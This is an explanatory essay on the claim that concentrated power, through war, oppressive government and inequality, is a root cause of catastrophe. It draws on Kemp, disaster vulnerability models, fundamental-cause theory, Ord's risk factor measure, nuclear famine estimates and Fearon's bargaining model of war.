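# War, oppressive government and inequality as root causes of catastrophe

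## What the claim says

War, famine, state collapse, climate change and the possible dangers of artificial intelligence mostly have separate experts and literatures. Some historians, political scientists and researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) argue that these disasters have a common source in how people hold power over one another. They point to rivalry between armed states, unaccountable governments and concentrated wealth. They argue that the distribution of power in a society explains more about a disaster than its trigger, such as a drought or an assassination.

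The strongest form of the claim is that concentrated power is a root cause of catastrophe, meaning that it lies behind many triggers, makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and continues to do so even when a society closes off one pathway to catastrophe. Its most prominent advocate is Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), who wrote a 2021 BBC article on who is endangering the planet and why. A CSER notice quotes his answer that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies have the same source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

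In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) uses the history of arms control to argue that a society which only builds safer technology, including controllable AI, is treating symptoms. In 1950 the world had one well-known global risk, nuclear weapons. Diplomats in the 1980s worked to cut the stockpiles by around 80 per cent, but these are growing again, and states have since begun new arms races over algorithms and killer drones. Kemp infers that whatever drives arms races will go on producing new weapons.

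That argument does not identify the dangerous actors. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) summarised Kemp's answer from the 2021 article. No individual can build a nuclear weapon at home or meaningfully change the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere through their way of life. Doing either takes money, staff and years of work without interference. Armed forces, fossil fuel companies and large technology firms have these, and almost nobody else does. The United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of nuclear weapons, and the United States, the European Union and China account for more than half of cumulative carbon emissions. These actors probably do not want to ruin the world, but they accept the risk because they compete with one another and keep the profits while the public bears the losses. Their resources also let them hide what they know, as fossil fuel companies did for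 decades about global warming.

Terrorists are a lesser danger in this analysis. FJehn cites a 2020 model of bioterrorism by Sandberg and Nelson, in which an attacker must complete a series of steps, from the first idea through testing and evading capture to production on a global scale. Each step takes resources, so a few powerful actors are more likely to complete them all than many weak ones, though cheaper technology could change that.

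The figures show that few actors have the means to cause a global catastrophe, but not that the danger is greater because they are few. If ninety states had nuclear weapons instead of nine, the arsenals would be less concentrated, but the chance of nuclear war would probably be higher. The argument is therefore easier to defend if it relies on Kemp's word "unchecked" and holds that the few are dangerous because the people who would suffer from their decisions cannot stop them.

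Some versions of the claim are stronger than the evidence could easily support. The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of an event at which Kemp spoke, attributes every major societal collapse, ancient and modern, to rising inequality, so a single well-documented exception would refute it. Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) calls inequality "a primary culprit", which leaves room for other causes. Kemp's book instead names human psychology, and the environmental changes that gave it scope, as the root causes, which makes concentrated power an intermediate cause.

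It is unclear how many of Kemp's colleagues at CSER share his answer. An Irish Times article about the book (2025) said that they too want to find the root weaknesses that leave societies destroyed by their challenges, but they could do that without agreeing that concentrated power is the main one. Other advocates approach the subject through AI. Stead and Hobbs warn in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that AI could let a very small group permanently disempower most of humanity. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world in its profile *Extreme power concentration*. These writers mostly treat concentrated power as an outcome to fear, while Kemp mostly treats it as a cause of other outcomes.

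Competing explanations trace catastrophe to technology, failed coordination or error. In the first, a sufficiently destructive weapon will do harm sooner or later, whoever holds it. In the second, many actors each pursue their own interest and together produce a result none of them wanted, which writers on risk call a multipolar trap. In the third, a false alarm or a bad line of code could be enough. Kemp does not treat the coordination account as a rival. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he noted how close multipolar traps come to his own theory and seemed to say that only societies built on domination fall into them.

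### Power and its sources

The classic definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), whose *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* defines it as the probability that a person dealing with others can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the source of that ability. Power in this sense is a matter of degree, and either an army or a reputation for holiness can supply it.

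In 2026 Stead and Hobbs restated the definition of power as the ability of an actor to secure the outcomes it favours, including against the resistance of others. The word "including" extends the definition to cases where nobody resists. For example, an oil company that keeps its research on warming secret meets no resistance, because outsiders don't know there is anything to resist. This is clearly power under the newer wording, though doubtful on a strict reading of Weber. Secrecy is too important to Kemp's argument for the definition to exclude it.

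Power is concentrated when two conditions hold: few actors have most of it, and the rest cannot effectively contest it. An elected government with a large army and budget meets the first condition, but may not meet the second if courts, a free press and the next election keep it in check. Power can also be concentrated for some government decisions and not others. The president of the United States must face voters, but has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, which an election cannot undo. FJehn notes that four key advisers are close to the decision, but the president does not need their consent.

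In *The Sources of Social Power* (four volumes, 1986–2013), the British-American sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power. Ideological power draws on the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. The priestly rulers of Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids near the Mississippi about a thousand years ago, had this power, and in Kemp's account they used human sacrifice to legitimise their reign. Economic power comes from control over what people produce, distribute and consume. A landlord with the only grain store in a district has a good deal of it. Military power is the organisation of concentrated and lethal violence. It made possible the coup that brought Mohamed Siad Barre to power in Somalia in 1969, even though the coup was bloodless. Political power is the central regulation of life in a territory. Barre's government exercised it by censoring the media, restricting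 foreign travel and making some kinds of speech punishable by death.

Barre's case shows one source of power turning into another, but the conversion is never guaranteed, and Mann held that none of the four sources is ultimately decisive. This is hard to reconcile with any version of the claim in which wealth inequality is the root of everything else. Kemp has a similar list (control of decisions, resources, violence and information), with the size, skills and health of the controlled population as an amplifier. His fourth item is broader than Mann's ideology in one respect, because it includes a bureaucracy's files and a technology company's data, which can give power over people who believe nothing their rulers tell them.

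### War, oppression and inequality

In these terms, inequality is a concentration of economic power, and oppressive government is a concentration of political power, usually backed by military force, over people who cannot remove it. War between states may follow when rulers who command armies confront one another with no authority above them. El Podcast linked the subjects in much the same way when it introduced Kemp, describing his work in its notes as examining how wealth concentration, surveillance and arms races erode democracy and raise the risk of global catastrophe.

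War is the hardest of the three to fit under the claim. Inequality and oppression both place a few people above many, whereas a war between states requires at least two powers, so power in the world must be somewhat divided. A single empire ruling the earth would end wars between states, but it would also be the greatest concentration of power in history. To include war, the claim's defenders have to blame either rulers who can commit a population to fighting without its agreement or the lack of any check on the states themselves. These hypotheses differ, because a world of democracies would remove the danger under the first but might not under the second.

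War, oppression and inequality also cause harm in different ways. In wars and purges, people kill on orders, and historians can often name the person who gave them. Inequality mostly does harm without orders, through hunger, illness or unrest, and researchers have to find its effects in statistics, where it is hard to separate from poverty and bad government. The three also occur together in many societies. By Kemp's figures, the Roman Republic was at war for well over 90 per cent of the time between 410 and 101 BCE, and the Roman Empire enslaved some 100 to 200 million people over its existence. War, oppression and inequality were so clearly linked in Rome that it is a poor case for finding out which of them did the damage.

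### Catastrophes, fast and slow

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risk is the subset that threatens humanity's long-term potential. Testing the claim on history requires a lower threshold, because the record consists largely of famines, wars and fallen states that spared most of the world, and contains no existential catastrophe. Even the fall of a state does not always count as a catastrophe. Kemp argues that Somalis were better off by almost every measure a decade after their state collapsed in 1991.

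A fast catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, does its damage within days to a few years. In a slow catastrophe, such as climate change, the damage builds up over decades or longer. A nuclear war could begin before anyone outside a small circle had the chance to object, so a defender of the claim must explain who belongs to that circle and what constrains them. Governments have had decades to act on climate change, so a defender must show that powerful actors obstructed efforts to limit it, and that those efforts did not fail simply because they were expensive and their benefits were far off.

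Events of the same type can be fast or slow. The Han dynasty in China fell within five years of a small popular uprising, while the western Roman Empire took most of a century to break into competing kingdoms. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 who lives to sixty and sees the large towns, the currency and the soldiers disappear. An aristocrat in southern France over the same years would have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes. As far as Kemp can tell, nobody at the time foresaw the end of these empires, which suggests that a slow catastrophe may be well advanced before its victims have any reason to contest it.

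Researchers on risk also separate the hazard, the thing that can do harm, from vulnerability, the condition of a society that decides how much harm it does. Suppose that the same drought destroys the same share of the harvest in two neighbouring countries. In one, newspapers report the first deaths, the opposition takes up the matter, and ministers who want to stay in office buy grain abroad and distribute it. In the other, censors suppress the reports, local officials inflate the harvest figures to please their superiors, and the army takes what grain there is for the capital. The hazard is identical and only the second country has a famine. (The example is invented, and it holds a great deal constant. A rich autocracy with full granaries might well come through better than a poor democracy with bad roads.)

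Concentrated power could create hazards or leave societies vulnerable to them. FJehn's essay gives nuclear weapons as an example of a hazard that people create directly, and infrastructure unprepared for a major volcanic eruption as a vulnerability that they leave in place. These two effects require different evidence. To show that concentrated power creates hazards, one has to find out who built the weapon or burned the fuel, and whether actors with stronger checks on their power would have acted differently. To show that it creates vulnerability, one compares societies that suffered the same shock under different governments.

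### Causing a catastrophe and being one

The causal claim discussed so far is that concentrated power brings about wars, famines and other disasters. Writers on existential risk often also claim that a permanent tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, whatever else it caused. Hagens, in *Existential risks*, lists dystopian futures alongside human extinction and societal collapse as risks on this scale. Stead and Hobbs count a severe and enduring disempowerment of most of the world's people as an extreme risk in its own right.

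The second claim can be true even if the first is false. A world government could end war, feed everyone and stabilise the climate, but be impossible to vote out, overthrow or outlive. Its power would have caused no ordinary disaster and may have prevented several. People who think self-government is a large part of what makes humanity's future valuable would still say that a catastrophe had happened. People who care only about welfare may disagree, and historical data can't settle the disagreement.

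Conversely, concentrated power might repeatedly cause famines and wars but always break up before it becomes permanent. A distribution of power can be bad and still be far from permanent if it can change. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that the three richest men are together worth over a trillion dollars, and she calls this a problem in its own right. She also observes that global income inequality is falling.

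Treating the claims as one leads to two mistakes. The first is that it can make the causal claim true by definition. If the loss of political rights counts as a catastrophe, then concentrated power "causes" catastrophe whenever it exists, and the claim can't be tested. A fair test has to count deaths, destruction and impoverishment, but not the tyranny itself. The second mistake is to use evidence for one claim to support another. Atrocities under past dictators support the causal claim, but they cannot show that a dictatorship could last for ever, since every earlier state has ended, after 326 years on average by Kemp's count. Stead and Hobbs think AI could change this, because a ruler with loyal AI systems might no longer need the generals and officials who could once have overthrown him.

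## What makes a cause a root cause

A week of rain, a badly built dam and a corrupt ministry may all help cause the same flood, but only the ministry is plausibly its root cause. Writers in three fields have tried to explain the difference. Disaster researchers trace floods and famines back through a chain of social causes. Medical sociologists ask why poor people keep dying younger even when the diseases that kill them change. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed a way to measure how much any factor adds to existential risk.

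### The pressure and release model

*At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003) argued that natural hazards explain only part of the disasters that follow them. People's vulnerability explains the rest, and the book's pressure and release model describes where that vulnerability comes from. The model starts with root causes, which are the ideologies that sustain a political and economic system and the arrangements that distribute power and resources within it. These causes are often remote in place or time. Dynamic pressures, such as rapid urbanisation or foreign debt, turn them into unsafe conditions for particular people. Disaster occurs when a hazard strikes people living in those conditions, putting them under pressure from both the hazard and their own vulnerability. The "release" is whatever makes them less vulnerable.

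A landslide in a hillside slum in Rio de Janeiro can illustrate the chain. Heavy rain is the trigger, and the unsafe condition is a poor family's house on a steep slope. The city has grown fast, and people who live by casual labour or street trading need to be near their customers. The ownership of urban land underlies that pressure and leaves the slope as the closest place these workers can afford. Rich people in Topanga Canyon, in greater Los Angeles, also live on unstable hillsides, but they choose to, can pay for engineering that makes slides rarer, and usually have insurance.

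Governments sometimes create unsafe conditions more directly. Before a deadly mudslide in Algiers in 2001, the authorities had cut and burned the forest above the city and blocked its storm drains, to deny hiding places to the armed groups they were fighting.

Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues condense the argument into a "pseudo-equation", R = H × V, in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an excerpt from the same book. The risk of disaster (R) is the product of hazard (H) and vulnerability (V), so if either is zero there is no disaster.

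The model supports only half of the claim about concentrated power, because it explains vulnerability but mostly takes the hazard as given. The account leaves out nuclear war on the ground that people produce it directly, and it acknowledges disasters in which social position made little difference. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide from Lake Nyos in Cameroon killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike. Social group apparently also made little difference in the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–1919.

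The boundary between root causes and dynamic pressures is also loose. The model treats a recent war as a dynamic pressure, but a war whose effects have lasted for centuries as a root cause. For the same reason, it counts the Spanish decision in 1521 to put what became Mexico City on the bed of a drained lake as a root cause. Age alone is a poor reason to call something a root cause, since that decision certainly contributed to a good deal of earthquake damage but explains nothing about famine or war elsewhere.

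### Fundamental causes of disease

*Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (Link and Phelan, 1995) starts from a failed prediction. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that class no longer made much difference to whether Americans fell ill. Better sanitation, mass immunisation and rising living standards had dealt with most of the ways poverty caused disease, so the association between the two should have disappeared, but it persisted and by some measures grew.

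New mechanisms had replaced the old ones. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more than richer ones. Once people knew that smoking was dangerous, those of higher status were less likely to start and more likely to quit, and smoking became one of the ways low status shortened lives.

Link and Phelan's explanation is that money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections help against almost any threat to health. For example, people with more of these resources can better avoid areas where cholera is a danger, and can reduce their risk from heart disease by living more healthily and getting the best treatment (Phelan and Link 2015). In this theory, a fundamental cause determines access to these resources, so it affects many diseases through many mechanisms and keeps affecting them as the mechanisms change. People of low social status, for instance, die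 at higher rates from all 14 major categories of cause of death in the international classification.

Under the theory, a fundamental cause can outlast the blocking of all its existing mechanisms only if new ones arise as diseases, risks, knowledge and treatments change. Without such changes, each blocked mechanism would weaken the association, and blocking all of them would end it.

Kemp's argument from arms control has the same structure. New arms races followed the cuts in nuclear stockpiles, much as smoking replaced bad sanitation as a health risk. Military technology also changes constantly, which meets the condition Link and Phelan set for their theory.

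The analogy is incomplete, though, because Link and Phelan explain which people fall ill, and total illness can fall while the differences between people remain. The incidence of diphtheria, typhoid and tuberculosis had dropped dramatically in the period that misled Kadushin. Concentrated power might similarly continue to determine who dies in catastrophes while catastrophes become rarer. Kemp's conclusion requires showing that the number or size of catastrophes depends on how power is distributed.

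The resources in the medical theory also protect the people who have them, whereas Kemp claims that the resources of a few endanger everyone else. Money and secrecy do carry over from one hazard to the next, as medical knowledge does from one disease to the next, but the history of disease offers little guidance on whether those who have them use them to create hazards.

### Ord's measure of a risk factor

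In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls something a risk factor if it raises the probability of existential catastrophe, even if it could not cause one by itself. His leading example is war between great powers. The contribution of a factor is the amount by which existential risk would fall if the factor went from its present level to its minimum. If X stands for existential catastrophe and f for the level of the factor, this is

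Pr(X | f = present level) − Pr(X | f = minimum level).

Suppose existential risk over a century is 10 per cent as things stand, and would be 7 per cent if the factor were at its minimum. The factor then contributes 3 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and real estimates are rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his own figures are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

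The formula has to compare the world as it is with the same world after somebody has changed the factor, and we can never observe the second of these. If the formula were read as ordinary conditional probability, a falling barometer would be a risk factor for storms, since storms are more likely when the barometer is falling.

Concentrated power is also a difficult case because risk may not be lowest when power is least concentrated. If minimal concentration meant a world of ninety nuclear-armed states, the formula could give concentrated power a negative contribution, even if dispersing power moderately would make everyone safer. A defender of the claim should therefore specify the alternative distribution of power rather than assume that less concentration is always better.

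Ord's measure gives the size of a factor's effect but not its place in the chain of causes. A common software fault could score as highly as a bad constitution. Writers on catastrophe often treat risk factors and root causes as the same thing. For example, McLoughlin and Mayersen's *Reconsidering Root Causes* describes a dominant approach to preventing genocide in which extreme violence results from the cumulative effect of "multiple risk factors or root causes".

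### Why the shares add up to 200 per cent

Suppose a catastrophe needs both a trigger, such as a false radar alarm, and a failing institution, such as a chain of command that allows a launch without a second check. Over some period, the alarm occurs with probability 0.2, the institution is failing with probability 0.5, and the two are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

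The risk falls to zero if engineers eliminate false alarms, or if the government repairs the chain of command and leaves the radar alone. On Ord's measure, each factor therefore contributes the whole 0.1, so each "accounts for" 100 per cent of the risk and the shares add up to 200 per cent.

These shares need not add up to 100 per cent, because each measures how much the risk would fall if one condition changed and the other stayed the same. With a third necessary condition, they would add up to 300 per cent. They can also add up to less than 100. If either the alarm or the failing institution were enough by itself, the risk would be 0.6. Eliminating the alarm would lower it by 0.1 and repairing the institution would lower it by 0.4, which together is about 83 per cent of the total.

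Showing that a cause accounts for a large share of a catastrophe doesn't show that it is the root cause. If one historian shows that a famine would not have happened without press censorship, another may be able to show the same about the drought, and they can both be right. Attributing the whole famine to censorship therefore doesn't rule out other causes or settle which one to tackle. Wisner and colleagues report a reviewer's worry that their interest in root causes distracts from less ambitious work by the state that saves lives. Lake Nyos gives this worry some support, because engineers later put pipes in the lake to release the gas safely, which required no change in who held power in Cameroon.

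An institution can still matter more than any single trigger, because it can turn many different triggers into catastrophes. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a chain of command has a flaw that would turn any of five triggers into a catastrophe, and that each trigger independently has a probability of 0.2. The probability of at least one trigger is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, so the risk of catastrophe is about 0.34. Eliminating one trigger reduces this risk only to about 0.30, whereas repairing the institution reduces it to zero. If new technology keeps adding triggers, removing them one at a time may never catch up. This is the strongest argument for addressing root causes, but it holds only if the real institution would turn many different triggers into catastrophes.

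### Four questions for each case

Taken together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask about any supposed root cause:

1. Would the catastrophe have been less likely without this condition?
2. Does the condition produce several kinds of catastrophe?
3. Does it precede them, or do they produce it?
4. Does it go on producing them when a society closes one pathway?

A drought is a poor candidate for a root cause if it leads to no other kind of catastrophe and does little harm once the country keeps reserves of grain. This is so even if the drought made a famine more likely and the famine did not cause the drought. Whether a condition made a catastrophe more likely also depends on what we compare it with. A dictatorship may look much worse compared with an elected government that has the same army and tax revenue than compared with a civil war.

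It is easy to exaggerate how many kinds of catastrophe a cause contributes to. Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Root causes*, from a United Nations University project, describes root causes as "surprisingly similar for many seemingly unrelated events". A list of disasters that share a cause is weak evidence of its breadth if somebody chose them because they share it. It is better to choose the kinds of catastrophe in advance and examine each on its own evidence, including those where power seems to have had little effect on the outcome.

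The direction of cause is harder to establish. Wars and emergencies often give rulers new powers, and some large wars may have reduced inequality, so if catastrophe and the distribution of power are correlated, either could be the cause. Link and Phelan had the same problem, since illness can make people poor, and they describe three ways researchers dealt with it.

One way to tell cause from effect is to find a situation in which the rival explanations predict different results. Bruce Dohrenwend and colleagues did this in Israel by comparing advantaged and disadvantaged ethnic groups of the same socioeconomic status. They concluded that low status did more to cause depression in women than depression did to lower their status. For schizophrenia, the evidence favoured the opposite direction. The direction can evidently differ between outcomes, which is a reason to study war and famine separately.

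Another way to identify a cause is to study a change that the victims' condition could not have caused. Car workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had worse mental health than workers whose plants stayed open, and their mental health is unlikely to have caused the closure. For governments, the nearest equivalent is perhaps the death of a ruler from natural causes.

Researchers can also measure the condition first and then wait to see what happens. Lisa Berkman and Leonard Syme recorded people's social networks in 1965 and found that those with the weakest networks had almost twice the risk of dying over the next nine years. A historian can similarly classify governments by how they ruled long before a disaster.

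Causation may also run in both directions. Disasters often leave their victims poorer and therefore more vulnerable to the next one, and a war could strengthen a ruler who then starts another. A condition in such a cycle can still be a root cause, but part of its apparent effect is due to earlier catastrophes.

Finding out whether the effect persists requires a case in which a society actually closed a pathway. Suppose censorship and unaccountable rule caused famines, and better transport then ended them. We would need to check whether the same kind of government went on to cause mass death in other ways. If it did not, better transport was enough to prevent the deaths, and the government was one necessary condition among several.

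### The regress, confounding and claims that nothing could refute

Any choice of root cause can look arbitrary, because the cause chosen must have causes of its own. Kemp traces war and famine to concentrated power, and traces that power to human psychology and changes in the environment. Interconnected Disaster Risks stops earlier in the chain and lists greenhouse gas emissions as a root cause, whereas Kemp attributes those emissions to powerful companies and states.

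A root cause can have causes of its own, so the regress does not refute the claim, but its defenders must say why they stop at power. They have a good reason not to go back to human psychology, which is presumably much the same everywhere and so cannot explain why some societies suffer more catastrophes than others. The environment is harder to rule out because it varies. One would have to compare societies that reached similar concentrations of power by different routes, such as conquest, control of grain or control of oil. If their records of catastrophe are similar, the concentration of power is probably the cause. If the records differ widely, whatever produced the concentration has effects of its own. Stopping at power also makes practical sense, because people have often changed how it is distributed but cannot change the history that produced it.

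Confounding by wealth is a more serious problem. Wisner and colleagues cite Red Cross figures on 2,557 disasters triggered by natural events between 1991 and 2000. The figures are grouped by countries' level on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income with health and education.

| Level of human development | Deaths per disaster | Loss per disaster (US$ millions) |
|---|---|---|
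| Low | 1,052 | 79 |
| Medium | 145 | 209 |
| High | 23 | 636 |

If the poorest countries also have the least accountable governments, anyone who compares countries carelessly will credit accountable government with benefits that came from stronger houses and better hospitals. The last column also shows how much the results depend on the measure, since the most developed countries suffer the worst property losses.

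Population size also confounds the comparison. Whatever its form of government, a country of a billion people can lose more lives in one famine than the entire population of a country of five million, so death rates are a better guide than totals. Rates don't help with nuclear weapons, because too few states have large arsenals for a statistical comparison.

Comparing governments at the same level of wealth would address this problem, but it can also hide part of their effect. If unaccountable rulers keep their country poor, poverty is one of the ways they make disasters worse, and holding it constant leaves that out. Link and Phelan similarly warn that adding the intervening mechanisms to a regression does not explain a fundamental cause away. A convincing study would give the result both with and without adjusting for wealth, and would look at the same country before and after a change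 in how it was governed. The estimates with and without the adjustment may still be far apart, with no statistical way to choose between them.

The last objection is that "power" can be stretched to explain any catastrophe. If a government causes a disaster, its power is to blame. If it fails to act, the powerful were negligent, and if it has collapsed, its former rulers left the country weak. When the term is this broad, no catastrophe could count against the claim.

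Neil Middleton and Phil O'Keefe made a related charge against Wisner and colleagues, accusing them of saying only that people are vulnerable because they are poor and lack resources, and that they are poor and lack resources because they are vulnerable. Wisner and colleagues replied that poverty concerns a person's relations with others in society, while vulnerability also depends on the physical environment at a particular time. They added that a vicious circle, in which each disaster makes the next one worse, is not a tautology. Their reply is sound as long as researchers measure vulnerability separately from the damage, but the critics are right if researchers infer it from the number of deaths afterwards.

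The same rule applies to power. Researchers need to judge how concentrated power was before the disaster from facts such as whether voters could remove the government, whether newspapers could criticise it and whose consent it needed to go to war. They also need to say in advance what evidence would show that their claim is wrong. The claim would be wrong about famine if, among countries of similar wealth, famines were as common and as deadly under governments that voters could remove as under those they could not. Researchers should not then try to save it by blaming some hidden concentration of power.

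## War and rivalry between great powers

Great powers are states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against their rivals. Many writers on existential risk consider war between great powers a leading risk factor, although no past war came close to ending humanity. World War II killed about 75 million people, some 3 per cent of the world's population, and the population soon recovered. A war would have to be about 30 times as deadly to kill everyone.

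War ranks high partly because of its effects besides killing. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh, describes several ways rivalry could lead to catastrophe. Fear of war drives states to build extreme weapons. The United States made the first atomic bombs during World War II, and it and the Soviet Union developed missile submarines and intercontinental missiles afterwards, when each feared attack by the other. Rivalry also obstructs cooperation on shared dangers. Russia and the United States, for example, reportedly held up a strong treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Finally, a civilisation that survived a war might be too weak to survive the next disaster.

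The expectation of war can cause arms races and make treaties fail, even if no war breaks out. Their net effect on risk is unclear because, as poppinfresh points out, frightened states also develop defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guessed that this risk would fall by something like a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points, if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. poppinfresh arrived at a similar number, a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100, and put the chance of a war deadlier than World War II at about 10 per cent. The two estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because Ord's includes the effects of living under the threat of war, which poppinfresh left out as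 too uncertain to model. Both are also informed guesses, and poppinfresh expects some of the underlying probabilities to change tenfold with more research.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might occur far from the explosions. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and would block sunlight for years. In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would have no food at the end of the second year if international food trade stopped.

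| Scenario | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest war | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest war | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These estimates depend on a long chain of assumptions. The amount of soot is one of the least certain, and a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory concluded that a limited exchange was highly unlikely to cool the world significantly. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found relatively large uncertainty about fires and their emissions and about the effects on ecosystems and societies, and noted that uncertainty accumulates along the chain.

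The death toll would depend on the human response as much as on the soot. In the same 2022 models, the harvest after the largest war between India and Pakistan could still feed everyone if countries shared food equally, wasted none at home and gave people all the crops now fed to livestock. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) examined the worst case, 150 million tonnes of soot, with and without trade. Rapid adaptation and continued trade could prevent many of the deaths, perhaps all, but adaptation would probably fall short if trade broke down. War would therefore both create the hazard and destroy the cooperation that could limit the harm.

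### The bargaining model

Because war is so destructive, it is puzzling that states fight at all. The political scientist Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most explanations of war leave this puzzle unsolved. They explain why a government might expect to gain from fighting, but not why the two sides fail to avoid the destruction by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided.

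His model has two states, A and B, dividing something they both want, such as territory. Let x be A's share, from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A and B the equivalent of c_A and c_B of the prize. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A, so A prefers any larger share to war. Fighting is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any division between

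p − c_A and p + c_B.

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and war would cost each side 0.1. A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. If they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, each is better off by 0.1 than it would be at war. Both also gain, though unequally, from any other division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this bargaining range equals the combined cost of the war, 0.2, so more destructive weapons widen it. The model thus gives some support to the view that nuclear weapons discourage war, but wars could still happen, and such weapons would make them more destructive.

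A range of settlements that both sides prefer to war exists under fairly weak conditions. The two sides must be able to divide the prize, or compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, and they must not enjoy gambling with their survival. Fearon doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible. For example, the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

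### Why bargaining fails

States can fail to reach a deal because each has private information about its own strength and resolve. Suppose state A believes it has a 0.8 chance of winning a war, while state B puts its own chance at 0.6. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the value in dispute, A will not accept less than 0.7 of that value and B will not accept less than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. In general, this happens when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs.

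Two states that disagree about who would win a war could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and explaining its war plans would have reduced its chance of winning. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

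Accountability at home can make war harder to avoid by giving leaders a reason to hide their intentions. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany was backing Austria, partly because the Social Democrats might have stopped supporting a government that looked like the aggressor. According to Fearon, this may have delayed a clear British warning until backing down had become difficult.

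Bargaining can also fail even when both sides know everything, if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. This commitment problem is most serious when power is shifting. This example uses invented numbers in a many-period version of Fearon's model. The prize is worth 1 in each period, and each future period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so the prize's total value is 10. Side A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 now but will be 0.7 from the next period on. War reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner takes the prize permanently.

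If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, A will be strong enough to demand 0.8 in every later period, leaving B with 0.2. Even if A gives B the entire prize in the first period, B's total is only 1 + (0.2 × 9) = 2.8, so B attacks. Both would do better than in a war if B kept a permanent share of 0.6, because B would get 6 instead of 5 and A would get 4 instead of 3. But nobody can make A keep a promise to share the prize that way once it is stronger.

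In this model, B attacks because of the peace it would otherwise have to accept, and it need not fear a later attack by A. German leaders similarly worried about Russia's growing strength before 1914, although Fearon thinks this made them more willing to take risks and did not cause the war by itself. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power underlie several kinds of commitment problem, including disputes over territory that would strengthen whoever gained it. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it believed he would use them to press for more.

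An advantage in striking first can also make agreements hard to keep. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, each side is tempted to break any agreement. With costs of 0.1 each, an advantage above 0.2 would be enough. Fearon considers advantages this large rare, and thinks smaller ones contribute to war by narrowing the range of agreements both sides would accept.

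### Leaders who do not pay for war

So far the model has treated each state as a single actor that suffers all the harm its wars bring it. Fearon knew this was unrealistic. He described leaders who gain from wars while their people suffer as "very important empirically", but left them out of his analysis. Such leaders are central to the claim that unchecked power causes catastrophe. We can see their effect in the first example, where A has a 0.6 chance of winning and B will concede up to 0.7, by changing only how war affects A's leader.

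| What war means for A's leader | Least A's leader accepts | Divisions that avoid war |
|---|---|---|
| Bears A's full cost of 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Bears a tenth of that cost | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Bears none of it | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Bears none, and expects a private gain of 0.15 from fighting | 0.75 | None |

A leader who is safe from the losses of war has less reason to compromise, but in this model that safety does not eliminate the range of settlements both leaders would accept. Even if neither leader lost anything by fighting, both would accept the division at 0.6. Unaccountable rule still makes war more likely, because when the range is narrower, the misjudgements and shifts of power described above are more likely to rule out every settlement in it. The range disappears only if a leader gains something from fighting that the settlement does not provide, such as glory,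 plunder or an excuse to arrest opponents.

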